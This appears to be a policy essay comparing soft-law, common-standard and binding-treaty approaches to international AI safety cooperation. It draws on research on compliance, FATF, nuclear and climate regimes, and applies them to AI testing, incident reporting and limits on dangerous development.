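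The EU's recovery fund combined money with dated milestones during a pandemic that gave governments their own reasons to act. Japan received repeated criticism of its inspections in 2016, but by then three reactors had melted down and the government had replaced the regulator. The nuclear and climate reviews differ in secrecy, expertise and age, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the nuclear reviewers ask so many more questions. An AI agreement that copied one of these features without the others could easily have a much smaller effect.

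### Why governments choose soft law

An agreement can be hard in some respects and soft in others. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) adopts Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's definition, under which hardness depends on how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige governments, and whether a third party such as a court can interpret them. FATF's recommendations are precise but not legally binding, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety is binding but mostly states general principles.

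Abbott and Snidal (2000, reprinted in Ku and Diehl's *International Law*, 2009) argue that hard law makes a government's promises more credible. Governments often choose soft law anyway because it is easier to agree on and leaves national authorities more power. It also lets them change course when nobody is sure what will work, and allows governments with different aims to compromise. Most of these reasons applied to EU governments in 1997, when their welfare systems were too different for common employment laws, and all of them apply to AI today.

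Soft law may also encourage governments to promise more. Victor (2016), in *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation*, draws on research into European agreements on acid rain. Governments were wary of binding commitments they might not be able to honour, but they accepted "stretch" goals in non-binding texts. In the North Sea, regular high-level conferences and reviews helped turn such goals into plans that governments followed. Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, also found that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in soft-law institutions.

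Those goals were sometimes less demanding than they looked. *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997) describes how the costly North Sea commitments on nutrient pollution applied only to ecologically sensitive areas, which each government identified for itself. Norway's parliament classified the country's entire coast as sensitive, while Britain declared that its North Sea coast had no sensitive areas.

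Soft law can also leave policy largely unchanged. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports the views of informants in four high-income countries four years after the code was adopted. Most reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code, as did most informants in an earlier study, eleven months after its adoption.

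### What a high compliance rate shows

In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that governments generally comply with treaties even though other governments rarely punish them for breaches. They blamed most breaches on vague wording or a lack of money and staff, and thought the best remedies were clearer rules, technical help and openness.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that governments may comply because the treaties require so little. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent. She finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

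Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because governments gain more by cheating. In one of their models, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each can punish the other by suspending the deal. Two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the required punishment would rise with depth in any similar model.

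The historical examples fit the argument fairly well. The SALT II arms treaty limited missile launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade rules, by contrast, became more demanding in the 1990s while governments made penalties much harder to block.

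The same warning applies to the nuclear security pledges, and to the Kyoto Protocol, whose 36 full participants all met their targets partly because former communist economies had collapsed. A low completion rate can be just as misleading. If one government promises a 10 per cent cut in some risk and achieves it, while another promises 40 per cent and achieves 20, the second has cut the risk by twice as much but kept only half its promise. For the same reason, compliance alone is a poor measure of Victor's stretch goals.

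Another reply is that punishment only helps when a government could comply and chooses not to. Many of the poorest countries that do badly in FATF's evaluations lack the staff to do better. Downs and colleagues also concede that some treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts in weapons without providing for punishment. They doubt that much follows from these treaties, because the Soviet political system soon disappeared.

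Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, found that help and punishment work best together. When a government is at risk of breaking EU law, the Commission can offer funding, extra time and advice on what the rules mean. If a breach persists, it can negotiate, take the government to court and finally seek penalties. In Tallberg's account, this sequence ends most of the breaches that the Commission detects. But it depends on institutions that are independent of the government involved, and few international agreements have them.

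### Three approaches compared

Governments can agree to process-only review, to a common standard with ratings, or to binding rules on the substance of policy. The Paris Agreement belongs mostly in the first group even though it is a treaty.

Process-only review is usually the quickest to agree on. EU governments went from a declaration on AI to the Coordinated Plan in eight months, while the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the WHO's tobacco treaty, warns that treaty negotiations are costly and can fail or produce an unworkable text. A common standard is in between, because a small group can write one fairly quickly but learning to rate countries against it takes longer. FATF was more than twenty years old before it began to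 grade countries on their results as well as their laws.

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, whereas only 36 countries took full part in Kyoto's binding targets. FATF has persuaded more than 200 countries and territories to commit to its standards, partly because staying outside can be expensive. But Poirier and Hoffman reviewed 224 studies and, in their summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report signs that treaties have smaller effects when more governments negotiate them. They suspect that each additional government weakens the text.

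Binding rules have the greatest potential for depth, but legal form alone seems to add little. Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that looked likely to help. Oversight, complaint procedures and transparency were not associated with better results. These findings are discouraging for a treaty that only requires governments to report. They don't prove that adding sanctions to a given treaty would make it work, because governments choose which treaties to enforce, and many treaties have attracted few good studies. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* calls the research comparing binding and non-binding obligations equivocal.

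Common standards can produce a lot of legislation, but FATF's experience suggests that practice changes much less.

Proof of compliance depends more on inspection than on whether a commitment is legally binding. In the 1920s the Washington Naval Treaty bound its members to limits on their warships, but the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. According to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. FATF's evaluators, who visit countries and interview officials, probably know more about a government's behaviour than the naval powers knew about each other's. Process-only review provides the weakest proof because it relies largely on what governments say about themselves.

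Soft commitments are also the easiest to revise. The OECD changed its AI principles twice within five years of adopting them. An amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took eleven years to enter into force, and a protocol to the tobacco treaty took six. Binding rules can be quicker to change if legislators let an agency update the details. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act does this for the computing power threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk. But governments can use flexibility to weaken a rule as well as to update it. If the rule is binding, they at least have to weaken it openly, as the EU did when it postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

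### Matching the method to the problem

Borrás and Radaelli propose that governments choose a method based on whether anyone knows the solution to the problem, how much one country's policy affects others, and whether the problem is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by defecting. Company taxation is an example. EU governments could protect their revenue by agreeing on a minimum rate, but each could then attract companies by going below it.

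The table below, simplified slightly from theirs, shows what they recommend for the EU. "Learning" means searching together for a solution, and "convergence" means getting every country to adopt a known one.

| Effects on other countries | Does each gain by defecting? | Solution unknown | Solution known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Open method for learning, with incentives or sanctions | Binding law |
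| Large | No | Open method for learning | Binding law, with the open method for convergence |
| Medium | Yes | Open method for learning, with incentives to cooperate | Open method for convergence, with sanctions |
| Medium | No | Open method for learning | Open method for convergence |
| Small | Either | Neither method | Neither method |

The two uses of the open method need different kinds of review. If governments are still looking for a solution, Borrás and Radaelli advise against setting detailed targets and grading countries. Reviewers should instead find out why a policy worked in one place and whether it would work elsewhere. Once governments know the solution, targets, comparisons and pressure on laggards make more sense. The EU has often tried to use one process for both purposes. Targets then discouraged experiments, while governments that failed to converge faced little pressure.

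The table is an untested way of reasoning about policy, and people can disagree about where a problem belongs in it. It also assumes the EU's institutions, which can often pass a law that binds members who voted against it. Outside the EU, a government can normally refuse to join a treaty, so "binding law" may be the right answer for a global problem and still be unavailable.

### Three AI safety tasks

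Testing methods belong under "solution unknown". Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably. There is even disagreement about what a result means. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help someone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help either.

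A better test developed in Japan is useful in Canada, and Japan usually loses little by sharing it. Because the effects on others are large and countries have little reason to defect, the recommended approach in the table is learning. The network of AI safety institutes already does this through joint exercises. Grading countries on their tests now could push institutes to settle on a poor method too early. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, similarly favour several overlapping efforts over a single global body, because some will fail and others can learn from them.

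If test results decided whether a company could release a model, a government could attract developers by offering an easy test, just as it could attract companies with a low tax rate. Institutes could still develop methods together, but someone would have to check that each country applied the agreed test properly.

Governments know much more about how to organise incident reporting. They must decide which incidents count, who must report them, to whom and by when. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, though early definitions will need correcting. The effects on other countries are large, because a fault in a widely used model may appear in many places within days. The table therefore points towards combining binding law with convergence. National laws could require companies to report, and governments could adopt a common standard for the form and content of reports.

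Without shared definitions, even honestly reported figures would mislead. Suppose two countries each have 10 AI incidents that injure someone and 90 serious malfunctions that do not. If one counts only the incidents that cause injury and the other counts both kinds, they will report 10 and 100 incidents, though they are equally safe. *International “Standards” and International Governance* (Abbott, 2000) distinguishes standards that coordinate behaviour from standards that limit it, and a common reporting form mostly coordinates. Governments have little reason to oppose such a form, but they may have reason not to fill it in. A company that reports honestly can look more dangerous than a competitor that reports nothing, and a government may want to hide a failure in its own security services. Reporting therefore also needs audits and penalties.

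Limiting dangerous development is the hardest of the three tasks. Such development in one country could have enormous effects on others, and a country that continues while others stop may gain a military or commercial lead. This is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would rather continue regardless of what the others do, even though all would be safer if everyone stopped. A government convinced that its own model would cause a catastrophe would have reason to stop even if others continued, but governments disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is.

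It is also unclear where to set the limit. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. These figures would need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In the table, learning with incentives or sanctions suits problems whose solution is unknown, and binding law suits those whose solution is known, so process-only review fits neither case.

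A national plan alone provides neither the inspections nor the penalties that can deter a country from breaking its commitments. Suppose a prohibited training run is worth $10 billion to a country, which keeps the benefit even if inspectors discover the run. If they have a one in four chance of discovering it, the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter the country. If better inspection raises the chance to four in five, a penalty just above $12.5 billion is enough.

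*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that disarmament treaties need independent inspection because each state has a stake in whether the others comply. Human rights treaties rely more on reports and complaints because states do not exchange concessions in them as they do in trade agreements. Some companies sell made-to-order DNA, some of which could be used to build a pathogen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that if one country leaves these companies unregulated, dangerous customers can go there.

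Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would combine learning with enforcement. A network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes could improve their tests without governments having to renegotiate the whole agreement. The main obstacle is getting governments to consent to such a treaty, since Kerry and colleagues expect little room for deep cooperation between the United States and China in bodies such as the UN.

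### A step towards law or a substitute for it

Borrás and Radaelli suggest that governments can use the open method to prepare for a law when disagreement over who has the power to legislate is blocking it. There is some evidence that early cooperation can do this. European governments spent two decades collecting and modelling data on acid rain before they agreed the Sulphur Protocol of 1994, a binding treaty. Negotiators used those models to calculate each country's target, according to *Compliance with Environmental Treaties*, although the targets would deliver only about half the reduction that ecosystems needed. Because a framework treaty already existed, the case is better evidence that data collection can help strengthen an existing agreement than that a purely voluntary process turns into law.

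Trade is a similar case. Victor describes how governments began in the 1940s with simple agreements that suited their interests and tackled harder problems in later rounds of negotiation. But those agreements were treaties from the start, and governments had to strengthen enforcement as they took on deeper commitments. The OECD's voluntary definition of an AI system is now part of binding law, but this happened without any review of national policy.

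The best evidence that voluntary processes can replace binding rules is the Vienna Declaration of 2015, which governments adopted instead of the binding amendment on nuclear safety that Switzerland had proposed. Idema and Kelemen make the same criticism of the EU's open method of coordination, which they see as a distraction from formal EU law. A voluntary process gives ministers an achievement to announce, and opponents of regulation can then ask for time to see whether it works.

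A soft agreement can delay a binding one only if the binding one was achievable. The United States and Russia opposed the Swiss amendment, so the declaration probably displaced very little. The EU, by contrast, had the power to pass a law on AI. Governments there agreed on the voluntary Coordinated Plan in 2018, and the Commission proposed the AI Act alongside it in 2021. The plan did not prevent the law, but nobody has shown that it helped bring the law about.

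Shaffer and Pollack argue that the outcome depends largely on powerful governments. When these governments agree, they tend to use soft and hard law together, with one filling gaps in the other. When they disagree, each may promote its own texts in whichever organisation suits it, sometimes to undermine an existing rule. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food.

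AI currently looks more like the second situation. A government that dislikes the AI Act could cite the G20's Carolina Principles, which favour light regulation, and one that wants stricter rules could cite the Paris Call. More soft law would then give both sides more texts to cite without bringing a binding agreement closer.
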